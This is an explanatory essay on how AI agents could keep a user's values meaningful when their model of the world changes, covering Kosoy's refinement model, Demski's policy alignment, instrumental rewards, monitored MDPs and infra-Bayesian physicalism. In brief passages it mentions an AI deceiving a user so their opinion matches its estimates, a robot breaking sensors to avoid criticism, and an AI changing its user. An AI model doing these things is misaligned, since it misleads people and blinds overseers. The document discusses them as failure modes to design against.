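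Research on *causal abstraction* addresses the mismatch in level of detail more directly, by learning maps from a detailed causal model to a coarser one. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025), a map has no error if intervening in the detailed model and then translating the outcome gives the same distribution as making the corresponding intervention in the coarse model. A designer could use such a map to connect an AI's model to one that its user had written down. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) learns the coarse model as well as the map. This is less suitable here because the user's values may not make sense in the coarse model it finds.

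A designer may not need a map if the learned model is small enough to read. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) learns explicit POMDPs for simulated hallways, and the experimenters can then inspect the observation probabilities to find the hidden states that should be rewarded. But this requires someone to understand the new states, and de Blanc wanted a systematic translation partly because programmers may not understand their agent's learned ontology.

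## Keeping one ontology fixed and refining it

De Blanc's agent replaces its ontology and then has to repair its goal. An agent could instead keep the ontology that its goal refers to and treat everything it learns as further detail. Kosoy proposed a model of this kind in a 2022 AI Alignment Forum review of John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Wentworth had described a dilemma for an AI that serves a person: it may predict the world badly if it uses the person's own model, but the things the person values may have no definition in a better one.

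Kosoy responds that users learn. If a user has a fixed model of the world at all, it is best seen as a prior over many hypotheses. The user's values can then refer to one vague ontology that never changes, provided that each hypothesis includes a way of fitting the world into that ontology.

### A loose ontology and its refinements

The fixed ontology is a POMDP with Knightian uncertainty about its transitions. It has a set of states S₀, a starting state and a reward function r on S₀. For each state t and action a, it has a set K₀(t, a) of probability distributions over the next state and observation, instead of the single distribution in an ordinary POMDP. Each of these sets is closed and convex, so it includes its boundary and every average of its members.

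For example, a pond's owner might believe only the following about an untreated pond. A healthy pond stays healthy overnight with a probability between 0.5 and 1, and a sick one recovers with a probability between 0 and 0.2. In the morning, the surface is clear with a probability between 0.5 and 1 if the pond is healthy, and between 0 and 0.7 if it is sick.

A hypothesis about the world is a second model, usually more detailed, with its own states S and sets K(s, a). It comes with an interpretation map ι from S to S₀, which must send the starting state to the starting state. For every state s and action a, the map must also satisfy

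if p is in K(s, a), then ι∗p is in K₀(ι(s), a)

Here ι∗p is the distribution p after the map has merged states, so ι∗p(t, o) is the sum of p(s′, o) over all states s′ with ι(s′) = t. The reward in state s is r(ι(s)).

The condition has to be that one set lies inside the other, although Kosoy words it more strictly, as a diagram that must commute. Taken literally, the diagram would make the two sets equal, and a model with one distribution could never refine an ontology with many. That would conflict with her statement that the hypotheses can be ordinary POMDPs.

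Suppose the biologist's model of the untreated pond has these invented probabilities, with the two low-oxygen states combined into one:

| Pond today | Tomorrow: oxygen, no toxin | Tomorrow: oxygen and toxin | Tomorrow: low oxygen | Surface clear in this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen, no toxin | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Oxygen and toxin | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Low oxygen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

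Let ι send both states with enough oxygen to "healthy" and the third to "sick". A clean pond then stays healthy with probability 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, and a toxic one with probability 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Both are between 0.5 and 1, and the other probabilities are also within the owner's ranges, so the model is admissible. If the toxic pond kept its oxygen with probability only 0.3, this map would break the condition.

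Unlike an exact two-state model, the owner's ontology allows both probabilities. It also allows the prediction of an agent that is unsure which kind of healthy pond it has, because that prediction is a weighted average of 0.9 and 0.6 and the range is convex.

### Why the ontology has to be loose

Suppose the owner's ranges shrink to the single numbers of the original pond model, in which a healthy pond stays healthy with probability 0.8, a sick one never recovers unaided, and the surface is clear with probability 0.9 if the pond is healthy and 0.4 if it is sick. Every hypothesis must then reproduce these numbers exactly. If the pond starts healthy, every hypothesis gives a clear surface tomorrow a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. The same argument applies on each later day, so the probability of any given sequence of observations is the same under every hypothesis. The agent can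 still update its belief about which state the pond is in, but not about which hypothesis is true. Kosoy calls such a learning agent degenerate.

With the ranges restored, two hypotheses might keep the original chances of a clear surface but differ in the probability that a healthy pond stays healthy, which is 0.9 under the first and 0.6 under the second. The probability of a green surface tomorrow is then 0.15 under the first and 0.30 under the second, so seeing a green surface tomorrow would double the odds in favour of the second.

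A designer can't avoid this by averaging the range from 0.5 to 1 into a single 0.75, since that would fix the number again. Kosoy has a more general objection to averaging. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, she says that any average leads back to ordinary Bayesian reasoning, whose guarantees cover only environments that match something in the prior. She developed infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind these sets of distributions, for agents in a world too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe (AXRP, 2021). The hypotheses in her model can therefore be loose too. The agent judges a plan by its worst case within each loose hypothesis and averages the results over the prior.

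But a loose ontology also leaves more doubt about what its own states mean. In the table above, a second map could count only the clean, well-oxygenated pond as healthy. A healthy pond would then stay healthy with probability 0.7 and a toxic one would recover with probability 0.1, and the owner's ranges allow both values. The two maps belong to the same model of the world, so they make identical predictions, and watching the pond can never change the probabilities the agent gives them. Yet a toxic pond gets a reward of 1 under the first map and 0 under the second. If the owner were certain that sick ponds never recover unaided, only the first map would be admissible. If every range ran from 0 to 1, any map that got the starting state right would be admissible, including one that counts a pond without oxygen as healthy.

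Kosoy leaves open what an agent can be guaranteed to learn when hypotheses are indistinguishable in this way. Widening the ranges allows the agent to learn more about the world but limits what its goal can mean.

### An agent that never abandons its ontology

An anonymous early comment on ontological crises pointed out that an agent whose prior and utility function are written in the same ontology can never abandon that ontology. If the world turns out to be different, the agent either becomes more and more confused or, if its prior is expressive enough, models its observations using the old concepts. The utility function still applies in both cases, so the agent doesn't face the kind of crisis de Blanc describes. But if people wrote the utility function, it may no longer match reality as they intended.

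The pond shows how this could happen. Suppose the owner calls a pond "healthy" if it has enough oxygen, and that ponds keep their oxygen overnight with probability 0.3 and never regain it. The surface is clear with probability 0.9 when there is oxygen and 0.4 when there isn't. No map fits this model into the owner's ranges, so the agent's prior gives it a probability of 0. If the prior contains only simple hypotheses, the agent settles on the least bad one and keeps being surprised. An expressive prior contains a hypothesis that predicts every sequence of surfaces correctly. Under this hypothesis, some ponds that have lost their oxygen still count as healthy for a while, which raises the chance of staying healthy to 0.5. The agent would then overestimate how many ponds are healthy and have no reason to suspect an error.

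Designers could reduce this risk by choosing wider ranges, but with the loss of meaning described above. People may treat their own ontologies similarly. Someone who studies quantum mechanics usually still cares about friends and gardens, and uses the new physics only where it improves a prediction.

### Whose beliefs should go with the user's values?

In Kosoy's model, the prior consists of refinements of the user's ontology, so it belongs with the user's values. She therefore wants the AI to take over both, and credits the idea to Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. Demski's *Policy Alignment* (2018) argues that an AI could know someone's utility function perfectly and still not be aligned with them. For an ideally rational user with probabilities P and utilities U, the AI should choose the action a that maximises

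Σₛ P(s | the AI does a when it knows e) U(s)

where e is what the AI knows and s ranges over complete states of the world. A standard value learner uses the same U but replaces P with its own probabilities.

The difference matters when the AI and the user disagree and have no time to settle it. Suppose an AI is 95% sure that a chemical will cure a pond, while the owner thinks it 20% likely and expects the fish to die if it fails. A cure is worth 1, dead fish 0, and leaving the pond alone 0.4. A value learner treats the pond, because the expected value by its own beliefs is 0.95, which is more than 0.4. An AI that uses the owner's beliefs leaves the pond alone, because the expected value of treatment is then only 0.2. Demski thinks the owner would want a helper to leave it alone. He also hopes that such an AI would accept correction more readily, since it could believe in its own plan and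 still recognise that people want it to defer to them.

Demski adds that behaviour alone can't separate a person's probabilities from their utilities. Someone who ignores a possibility may think it unlikely or may not care what happens if it is true, and their choices can be the same either way. An AI that learns probabilities and utilities together doesn't need to separate them.

The obvious objection is that human beliefs are poor. The commenter jbash emphatically didn't want a helper limited to what he already thought he would prefer, since the point of a smarter helper is to achieve things he couldn't foresee. Another commenter suggested that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers but can't explain how should buy the ticket, even though its user would object.

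Demski replies that a user's beliefs include beliefs about whom to trust. If the owner above thinks that a water analysis is right 95% of the time, and it predicts a cure, the owner's probability of a cure should rise from 0.2 to 0.19 / 0.23, or about 0.83. An AI with the owner's prior would run the analysis and then treat the pond. Similarly, if a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays a million, buying it is worthwhile on the user's beliefs if they think there is more than about one chance in a million that the AI really knows the numbers. A user who thinks the chance is lower has a reason not to want the purchase.

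*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021), a follow-up to Wentworth's post, gives the example of a psychiatrist who has won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression. Most people would trust this psychiatrist over themselves to judge how depressed someone is. A user can likewise believe that an AI tracks a hidden variable better than they do. The AI's estimates have to correlate with the truth, as the user understands it, and not with the user's opinion, because the AI could make that opinion match its estimates by deceiving the user.

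This reply doesn't help users whose beliefs about trust are bad, or who have no coherent beliefs to copy. Wei Dai, a commenter on *Policy Alignment*, was so unsure what his prior should be that he doubted it contained anything an AI ought to adopt uncritically. He would want the AI to find the correct probabilities if probabilities are objective, but might want it to use his own if they express how much he cares about each possible world. Demski conceded that the AI would have to work out which of a person's beliefs are irrational. He later clarified that he meant the prior people would endorse on reflection, not one extracted from their behaviour or their brains.

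That makes the proposal more attractive but also less definite. If reflection goes far enough, the endorsed prior may be the best one available, and a value learner with excellent beliefs would then act the same way. The two designs differ in practice when a user distrusts something and reflection wouldn't change their mind. Using the user's prior then leads to worse decisions if the distrust is mistaken, but protects the user if the AI's own beliefs are wrong. Since an AI with wrong beliefs would be just as confident, there is a good case for the user's prior where mistakes are irreversible. Another commenter suggested, as a compromise, that the AI rely on its own beliefs but ask for clarification whenever its plan differs too much from what the user's beliefs would recommend.

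### How the AI can do better than the user

In her review, Kosoy describes a puzzle about using the user's prior. To infer the user's values and prior from their behavior, an AI has to assume that they act almost optimally given that prior. But if the AI then acts on the same values and prior, it is hard to see how it could do better than the user.

Kosoy's answer is that the AI has different ways to act and observe. Suppose that a pond is equally likely to be healthy or sick, and that aerating it subtracts 0.3 from the value. Under the original pond model's probabilities, an owner who can see only the surface and hasn't yet looked should aerate, because the expected value is 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45, compared with 0.4 for leaving the pond alone. An AI with an oxygen probe can leave a healthy pond alone, for a value of 0.8, and aerate a sick one, for a value of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Its expected value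 is 0.5, although it has the same beliefs as the owner before it uses the probe.

Kosoy acknowledges that having better instruments doesn't seem to be what people mean by a smarter AI. She therefore counts a programmable computer among the AI's instruments, an approach she calls Turing reinforcement learning. The AI chooses a program, runs it and observes the output, much as it would read a probe. In effect, this gives the AI a richer set of hypotheses than its owner has. If the owner believes that an algae simulation predicts real ponds well but could never carry it out by hand, the AI can run it, and the output is evidence by the owner's own standards.

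The computer also helps answer an objection to Demski's version. Demski had suggested that an AI could outdo its user by searching longer for good plans and reporting the best one. A commenter doubted that the report would look good under the user's own beliefs. If there are a thousand pumping schedules and the owner has no idea which is best, announcing schedule 417 looks no better than announcing any other. Demski said he would try to prove that his proposal worked. On Kosoy's account, the AI can compare whole policies, and "run the planner and announce its result" has a high expected value for an owner who trusts the planner. Once the planner has produced 417, that schedule also has a higher expected value than the others under the owner's prior, updated on the planner's output.

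Kosoy's 2019 essay mentions a related scheme, delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent consults an adviser about dangerous choices. The agent converges to the policy that is best according to the adviser's beliefs, even though the adviser couldn't have produced that policy alone. In all these cases, the AI's advantage depends on what the user's prior implies about the new source of information. If the user considers the simulation worthless, the AI can't use it. The assumption of near-optimal behaviour also overestimates real users, and extra instruments don't make it more accurate.

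### One fixed ontology or a prior over many

Using a single fixed ontology avoids having to find a common scale for rewards defined over different ontologies. Every hypothesis uses the same reward function r, so a unit of value means the same thing in all of them.

But a fixed ontology limits what the user can value. An interpretation map can classify a toxic pond as healthy or sick, but it can't give it a third value that neither old state has. Loosening the transition probabilities doesn't help, because the list of states that can have different rewards stays the same. The ontology has to be detailed enough from the start for anything the user might come to care about. Kosoy's review describes how a user's values could work, but an AI would still have to find out which ontology its user has.

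The two approaches can be combined, although Kosoy's review doesn't do so. The AI would hold a prior over candidate ontologies, each with its own reward function and its own refinements. If i is a candidate ontology and h is a hypothesis that refines it, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σᵢ P(i) Σₕ P(h | i) E[rᵢ(ιₕ(s))]

where E averages over the states s that π leads to under h. For a loose hypothesis, the worst case replaces the average. Observations of the pond mainly change the probabilities of the hypotheses, and conversation with the owner mainly changes those of the ontologies. The owner's answers could also help to decide between two maps that no observation of the pond can tell apart.

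Suppose the AI is certain of the biologist's model but only 70% sure that the owner cares only whether the pond is "healthy" or "sick" and counts any well-oxygenated pond as healthy. The alternative is that the owner also distinguishes toxic ponds and gives them no value. A toxic pond with enough oxygen then has an expected value of 0.7. If the owner says that they would worry about a pond that looked and smelled fine, the AI's model of the world stays the same, but the probability of the simpler ontology falls to 0.34, as in the earlier example, and so does the expected value of the toxic pond.

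The combined version also has the problem of scale, but the designer needs a common scale only for the candidate ontologies, not for every model of the world the AI might adopt. Some candidates are redundant, because a detailed ontology that refines a simpler one and takes its rewards from it through the map is already among the simpler ontology's hypotheses. The detailed ontology needs a separate place in the prior only if its rewards distinguish states that the simpler one merges.

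## Defining values so that they apply in every ontology

An agent whose goal refers to one ontology needs a map from that ontology to every other one it might adopt. De Blanc's agent searches for the map, while the agent in Kosoy's 2022 review has one built into each hypothesis. Kosoy has also tried to define goals that apply in every ontology from the start. Her 2019 essay bases rewards on how the world would respond to an agent's actions. A later theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, bases them on which computations the universe runs.

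### A goal that no agent could learn

Kosoy motivates the 2019 approach with the earlier example of two hypotheses that no experiment can tell apart. The starting state has a reward of 0.5, and two other states have rewards of 0 and 1. From any state, one of the two actions leads to the state with reward 1 and the other leads to the state with reward 0. The agent knows all this except which action is which, and it can't find out because every state produces the same observation. Irreversible mistakes don't prevent learning here, since the agent can switch actions at any time.

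Suppose the two hypotheses are equally likely, and each day's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous day's. Whatever the agent does, its expected reward is 0.5 a day, for a total of 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. An agent that knew the right action would get 0.5 on the first day and 1 on every later day, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.5. The regret is therefore 4.5.

This world also shows why replacing a hidden reward with its expected value doesn't preserve regret. The expected value is 0.5 after every history, so the agent's expected total is still 5. But the reference agent's total also falls to 5, because its knowledge of where the actions lead no longer affects the score. The regret is now 0, even though the agent has learned nothing.

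Kosoy attributes the problem to the good and bad states having different rewards but no observable difference. Alice would have the same problem if she cared about a Flying Spaghetti Monster that had no effect on anything, but not if she cared about people in Africa, whose welfare someone can measure. Kosoy concludes that rewards should be assigned to states defined by their observable consequences, because a model's states are only labels.

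### States as patterns of response

An *instrumental state* specifies how the world would respond to every course of action. A one-step instrumental state gives the probability of each observation after each action. A two-step state also gives the one-step state that would follow each action and observation, and so on. With infinitely many steps, the state describes a complete environment. Two instrumental states differ only if some policy would lead to different observation probabilities in each.

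In the original pond model, the two states have these one-step responses:

| Pond today | Clear tomorrow if left alone | Clear tomorrow if aerated | Clear tomorrow if skimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Sick | 0.40 | 0.65 | 1 |

Every state of a POMDP has exactly one instrumental state, which an agent can calculate from the model. A reward function defined on instrumental states therefore assigns a reward to every state of every POMDP with the same actions and observations, without having to be translated.

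Kosoy requires the reward to be continuous, so that responses in the distant future matter only a little. It must also be *affine*, meaning the reward of a mixture is the same mixture of the rewards. De Blanc's translated utilities don't always meet this second condition.

This requirement rules out some rewards, because different components can produce the same mixture. Suppose there are two actions, leaving the pond alone and aerating it, and let p and q be the chances of a clear surface after each. The possible pairs (p, q) form a square. Its centre is an equal mixture of the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), and also of (0, 1) and (1, 0). If the reward were 1 at the corner (1, 1) and 0 at the other three, the centre would be worth 0.5 by the first calculation and 0 by the second. An affine reward has the form c + αp + βq, which gives the same answer both ways. With a single action and two observations,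 the square becomes a line segment, and each point on it is a mixture of the two ends in only one way.

For the pond's owner, the rule 2.5p − 1 gives a healthy pond a reward of 1 and a sick one 0. The rule also applies to the previous section's biologist's model of the untreated pond. A clean, well-oxygenated pond has a 0.79 chance of being clear tomorrow, a toxic one 0.55 and a pond with low oxygen 0.40, so their rewards are 0.975, 0.375 and 0. Unlike a reward for clear surfaces, the rule isn't vulnerable to skimming, because skimming makes a sick pond look clear today but doesn't change how it would look after a day left alone.

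### Estimating a reward by experiment

Kosoy proves that an agent can always estimate an instrumental reward by experiment. An experiment is a policy that is certain to stop eventually, together with a score for each record of actions and observations it might produce. For every instrumental reward between 0 and 1, there is an experiment with scores between −2 and 2 whose expected score equals the reward. Conversely, every experiment with bounded scores defines an instrumental reward.

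One experiment is to leave the pond alone for a day, then score 1.5 if the surface is clear and −1 if it is green. The expected score is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1 for a healthy pond and 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 1 = 0 for a sick one. The score is therefore an unbiased estimate of whether the pond was healthy when the experiment began, although every individual score is wrong. The experiment may have changed the pond's state, since a healthy pond has a 20% chance of falling sick while the caretaker waits for the result.

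Kosoy's own example shows how much damage this can do. Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants paperclips, has a closed box containing scrap metal, mechanical arms and destructive mice. Clippy controls the arms with levers on the outside and gets only hints of what is happening from the sounds inside. It can open a shutter to see the metal, but this makes the arms move chaotically and ruin the metal's shape. Clippy should therefore open the shutter occasionally while learning to use the levers, then keep it closed most of the time and make paperclips it can't see.

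Kosoy also proves a regret bound for a simplified case, in which the agent can see every state but doesn't know what the states mean. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can tell the metals apart by sight, but it has to test a ball to learn which metal is heavier. The bound implies that the agent's average regret per step approaches zero as it plans further ahead. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the planning horizon, so a horizon a thousand times longer reduces it to a tenth. When agents can see their rewards, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root, and the same increase reduces it to about a thirtieth.

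The bound is larger if experiments take longer or the set of possible reward functions is more complex. It assumes that every mistake can be undone. Kosoy left the harder case of hidden states for later work.

### Rewards behind a monitor

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) has since formalised a closely related problem in reinforcement learning. It adds a second process, called the monitor, to an ordinary MDP. The environment generates a reward at every step, but the monitor determines whether the agent sees that reward, an imperfect version of it, or nothing. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards, so the agent can be penalised for asking for feedback. The agent should maximise the sum of environment and monitor rewards, including those it never sees.

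One example is a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors in the home. Spilling water is bad even when the owner is out, so the robot shouldn't treat a lack of feedback as approval. It also shouldn't break the sensors to avoid criticism. It might sensibly wait until the owner is home to try experiments with uncertain results. Eventually, it should learn to judge its own work.

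Kosoy and Parisi et al. both relate their work to two earlier fields, active reinforcement learning and partial monitoring. In active reinforcement learning, an agent can accept a penalty to see its reward. Partial monitoring is the study of limited feedback in environments whose state doesn't change. Monitored MDPs are more general than either, because the agent's access to feedback can depend on things like where a person is standing or how much charge a device has left.

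*Beyond Optimism* (2024) includes a simple problem that resembles Clippy's box. An agent moves between cells and can press a button to turn monitoring on, which lets it see its rewards but carries a penalty. The agent does best by going to the rightmost cell with monitoring off and collecting a reward it can't see.

An agent that can never observe some rewards may have to choose without evidence. According to *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025), a monitored MDP whose rewards are never observable is hopeless, much like Kosoy's three-state world. Milder cases can be difficult too. An earlier method fills in missing rewards with estimates from a table, but it works only if the agent has observed the reward for every state-action pair.

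*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) takes a cautious approach. In its example, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent will never observe which. The agent assumes the worst about going left and takes the gold. This choice is minimax-optimal, meaning it gives the best result in the worst case.

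Caution doesn't help in Kosoy's three-state world, where the two actions have the same worst case. It would also make Alice treat any donation as a failure if she could never check its effects. But these models do let an agent care about something it can never observe, because the reward is a number that exists whether or not the monitor reveals it. An instrumental reward, by definition, can't depend on anything the agent can never observe.

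### Differences that nothing reveals

The caretaker in the pond example can only skim the water, which looks clear whether the pond is healthy or sick. Both conditions therefore have the same instrumental state and must have the same reward, so no instrumental reward can express an owner's goal that the fish be alive. Kosoy's comparison with the Flying Spaghetti Monster is less persuasive here, because a sick pond is an ordinary thing that anyone with an oxygen probe could detect. Giving the agent a probe would solve the problem, but what an agent can value would then depend on its instruments.

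The past raises a similar difficulty, because an instrumental state describes only future responses. If the owner drains and refills the pond, the fish's suffering can't affect the reward unless it left a trace. Kosoy also considers *semi-instrumental* rewards, which may depend on the agent's record of what it has done and seen. These cover more values, but an agent that lost its record might never be able to estimate its reward again. She finds instrumental rewards a better model of goal-directed behaviour, since any policy is optimal for some semi-instrumental reward.

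Kosoy is right that an agent cannot learn to pursue a goal if it can get no evidence about which actions promote it. But people may still have such goals, and a theory of what people value should be able to represent them.

The agent's own death causes trouble for a similar reason. Kosoy imagines a bodyguard robot that can save a person from assassins only by blocking the bullets with its body. If death means receiving a blank observation forever, all deaths are the same instrumental state and have the same reward, so the robot has no reason to prefer a death that saves the person to one that doesn't. Kosoy considers treating the dead robot as a ghost that can't act but still receives observations, such as what a camera in the room would have recorded, but thinks this is too fragile to guarantee sensible behaviour. A designer could also allow many dead states with different rewards, but then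 the agent would again have a goal it couldn't learn to pursue.

Kosoy's preferred answer is delegative reinforcement learning, the scheme with an adviser from the previous section. The rewards of living states would have to be instrumental, but those of dead states could be anything, because the agent would rely on the adviser's beliefs about dead states. She expects that a regret bound is possible but hasn't proved one. If the advice was compatible with a goal that calls for shutdown, the agent would help shut itself down, and it would need the adviser's approval to create other agents. Kosoy speculates that people who die for others are similarly relying on society's advice, which would explain sacrifices by individuals but not a sacrifice by humanity as a whole.

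### Starting from the user's ontology

People don't usually describe what they want as a pattern of responses. The pond's owner prefers "healthy" to "sick". This preference determines an instrumental reward at only two points and their mixtures. Kosoy leaves open how to extend such a reward to the other instrumental states.

The rule 2.5p − 1, based on how the pond would look if left alone, fits the owner's two states, but so does 4q − 2.6, based on how it would look after aeration. The two rules can give very different values to other states. If the biologist's toxic pond has a 0.65 chance of being clear after aeration, the first rule gives it 0.375 and the second gives it 0, the same as a sick pond. Both rules also assign a higher value to a pond that is certain to look clear (1.5 and 1.4, respectively) than to a healthy one.

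Kosoy suggests looking for the extension that varies least, but expects there will usually be ties. She also suggests choosing the reward whose experiment has the shortest computer program, or averaging over many extensions with more weight on the simple ones. None of these methods uses what the owner would say about toxin, a weakness they share with de Blanc's maps. The advantage is that a designer would have to choose only once, and the resulting reward would apply to every later model.

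Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, says the drawback of the instrumental approach is this lack of a natural way to specify rewards. The alternative is a *hidden reward*, defined on a loose ontology that each hypothesis refines, as in her 2022 review. Hidden rewards are easier to specify but harder to learn about, so she proposes studying which of them are also semi-instrumental, since those could be easy both to specify and to learn about.

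Kosoy also wants the ontology to be *undogmatic*, which means it allows every possible pattern of observations. The loose pond ontology from the previous section fails this test. If the pond starts healthy, the owner's ranges imply at least a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of a clear surface tomorrow, so they exclude a pond that is certain to turn green. Kosoy sees no reason to expect the world to stay within limits that come only from how someone describes their values. Ideally, an undogmatic ontology would also allow learning, and its rewards would depend on more than observations. An ontology whose states are the instrumental states themselves can meet all these conditions, and Kosoy later found many other examples, including finite ones.

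### Valuing computations

An instrumental reward applies in every ontology, but only for agents with the same actions and observations. An owner who looks at the surface and an AI with an oxygen probe have different observations, so their rewards are defined over different spaces. Ogren (2025) points out in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that this makes it hard even to define what it means for two agents to want the same thing.

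Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel and discussed on AXRP, makes every agent's values depend only on which computations run and what their results are. Ogren describes it as a formal version of the view that a thing exists if the universe runs a particular computation, anywhere and in any way. Kosoy has since renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism.

Each hypothesis has its own set of physical states. One hypothesis might describe the world with particles and another with fields. Each also includes joint beliefs about its physical states and the results of computations. The *bridge transform* turns these joint beliefs into beliefs about which computations are running. The agent applies the transform to each hypothesis separately, discards the physical states, and then combines the hypotheses according to its prior, so it never has to translate one kind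 of physical state into another.

The transform in effect counts a computation as running if and only if the physical world would be different if the result were different. Ogren's example is 7 × 9. If someone has typed it into a working calculator, the computation is running, because the display depends on the answer. It wouldn't be running if nobody had ever worked it out and no 63 objects had ever stood in a 7-by-9 grid, since nothing in the world would then depend on the answer.

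The dependence can be partial. Suppose, as an invented example, that a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if a certain large number is prime and 0.2 if it isn't. The agent doesn't know whether it is prime. These probabilities fit a mixture of two cases:

- With probability 0.3, the lamp ignores the number and is on two times in three.
- With probability 0.7, the lamp is on exactly when the number is prime.

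The lamp is then on with probability 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 for a prime and 0.2 otherwise. Under the theory, the chance that nothing is testing the number is at most 0.3.

This works only if the agent's uncertainty about the number is Knightian. With ordinary probabilities, the transform would imply that nearly every computation is always running.

### One correct ontology for values

When a reader asked Kosoy how the physical states were supposed to help identify the right ontology, she replied that they weren't supposed to. The theory deals with the problem by using a single ontology that it takes to be correct, which consists of the results of computations and the facts about which of them the physical world reflects. Agents can still be uncertain about physics, and their hypotheses can differ on which physical states exist. But using a single ontology is a different answer from her proposal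 to be uncertain about the ontology of a user's values.

Kosoy and Appel decided against giving each hypothesis a map from its physical states to the ontology of the agent's values, like the interpretation maps in Kosoy's later review, because those values would then have too much influence on the agent's beliefs about physics. If a hypothesis already contains a definition of a healthy pond, adding the claim that gravity doubles when every pond is healthy takes only a few more words. A prior that favours short hypotheses would therefore give that claim too much probability.

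Ogren describes the same problem in agents whose hypotheses are about their own observations. Such an agent would give too much credence to the idea that a basic constant of physics will double if every pixel in its camera turns the same colour. A physicalist agent wouldn't, because a description of those pixels in terms of fundamental physics is very long.

The user's ontology still has to be turned into computations, so Kosoy and Appel treat it as a program that calculates each new state from the previous state, the agent's action and a choice made by nature. A history in which the pond stays healthy counts as real if the universe runs the program along that history. For an agent that wants diamonds, someone must first choose the theory of physics that defines a diamond. Classical and quantum definitions might agree in our universe but differ in others. Kosoy and Appel consider the choice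 between them a matter of definition, with no single right answer.

The pond example raises two difficulties for this approach. The pond's states change with certain probabilities, and Kosoy and Appel left probabilistic theories as an open problem. A real pond also may not run its owner's rough model of ponds. If the model is inaccurate, perhaps nothing in the physical world depends on the results of the model's program, and under the theory there would then be no healthy pond to value.

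### Outcomes worse than nothing

The original bridge transform can establish that a computation is running, but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the world could still reveal it. Since the agent judges plans by their worst case, it acts as if every computation it dislikes were already running, so it has no reason to prevent any of them. The agent therefore never treats running more computations as making things worse, which Kosoy and Appel call the *monotonicity principle*.

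It has the strange consequences that destroying the whole universe is always the worst possible outcome and that creating a separate world is never bad, whatever happens there. Kosoy gives the example of an agent that cares only about experiencing a red room and a green room. The agent must rank having neither experience as worst and having both as best, so it can't regard the green room as worse than nothing. Similarly, the pond's owner couldn't prefer an empty pond to one full of suffering fish.

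A commenter objected that people easily imagine outcomes worse than destruction, and asked how the theory could describe such outcomes. Kosoy answered that she didn't know. She and Appel thought the most plausible explanation was that people aren't perfect physicalists, since their ancestors had no need to be. Other possibilities were that the theory was wrong or that its odd conclusions were correct.

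Ogren presents a revised version and credits its mathematics to Kosoy. This version's *conservative* bridge transform starts from the possibilities in which as few computations run as the hypothesis allows. An agent using it can therefore conclude that a computation isn't running, and can want to keep it from running.

The revision has a drawback. Making a hypothesis more specific can add possibilities under the conservative transform, but never under the original one. In Ogren's counterexample, there is one physical state and a computation whose result is either 1 or 2. If the hypothesis allows both results, the conservative transform implies that the computation isn't running. If the hypothesis allows only the result 1, the transform implies that the computation is running, which the less specific hypothesis ruled out.

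Ogren thinks the biggest remaining gap is the lack of a learning theory, because nobody has proved a regret bound for physicalist agents. Physicalism can represent values that instrumental rewards can't, but it lacks the kind of guarantee that led Kosoy to restrict rewards in 2019.

### Finding the user among the computations

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes how an AI might use this theory to learn someone's values. Kosoy originally called the protocol *physicalist superimitation* and has since renamed it Computational Superimitation. The AI treats the user as a program that the universe is running, infers that program's goals, and pursues them more effectively. The protocol is still informal, and Kosoy says the case for her wider research programme is much stronger than the case for this protocol.

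For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would:

1. Find the computations that are running and pick out the ones that are agents.
2. Identify the user among them, and discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one.
3. Infer the user's utility function.

It would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility, where each hypothesis uses the utility function of its own user.

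Kosoy proposes recognising agents by measuring how well a goal explains a program's behaviour. A program scores highly if it does well by some utility function and prior that are much simpler to describe than the program. Any program can be assigned the goal of doing exactly what it does, but that goal takes as long to describe as the behaviour, so it doesn't raise the score. Kosoy conjectured that the behaviour of an ideal agent with a known prior would almost determine its utility function. She later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, although other versions might be true.

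The AI could start in a room with one person, who reads its output on a terminal while a camera records their reactions. It could then identify the user as the agent with the shortest causal loop with it. The AI would take its goals only from the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing the user.

This approach has an advantage over watching someone's choices because a program also specifies what they would do in situations that never arise. An AI that found the right program could predict how the owner would react to the biologist's report even if the owner never read it. Both parties' values would also be about computations, so differences in their sensors wouldn't matter.

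But the protocol depends on what kind of agent a person is, and Kosoy isn't sure whether to model people as physicalists or as *Cartesian* agents, which treat their own actions and observations as fundamental. If people are Cartesian, the AI would have to translate their goals into facts about computations. Under the original theory, it would then ignore any computation that the user wanted to prevent. Kosoy thought this might not matter much, since the AI would have little incentive to run such computations. The revised theory removes that problem, but the AI would still have to translate the user's goals. Kosoy has also sketched an AI that would give the user's viewpoint the special status that a Cartesian agent gives its own.

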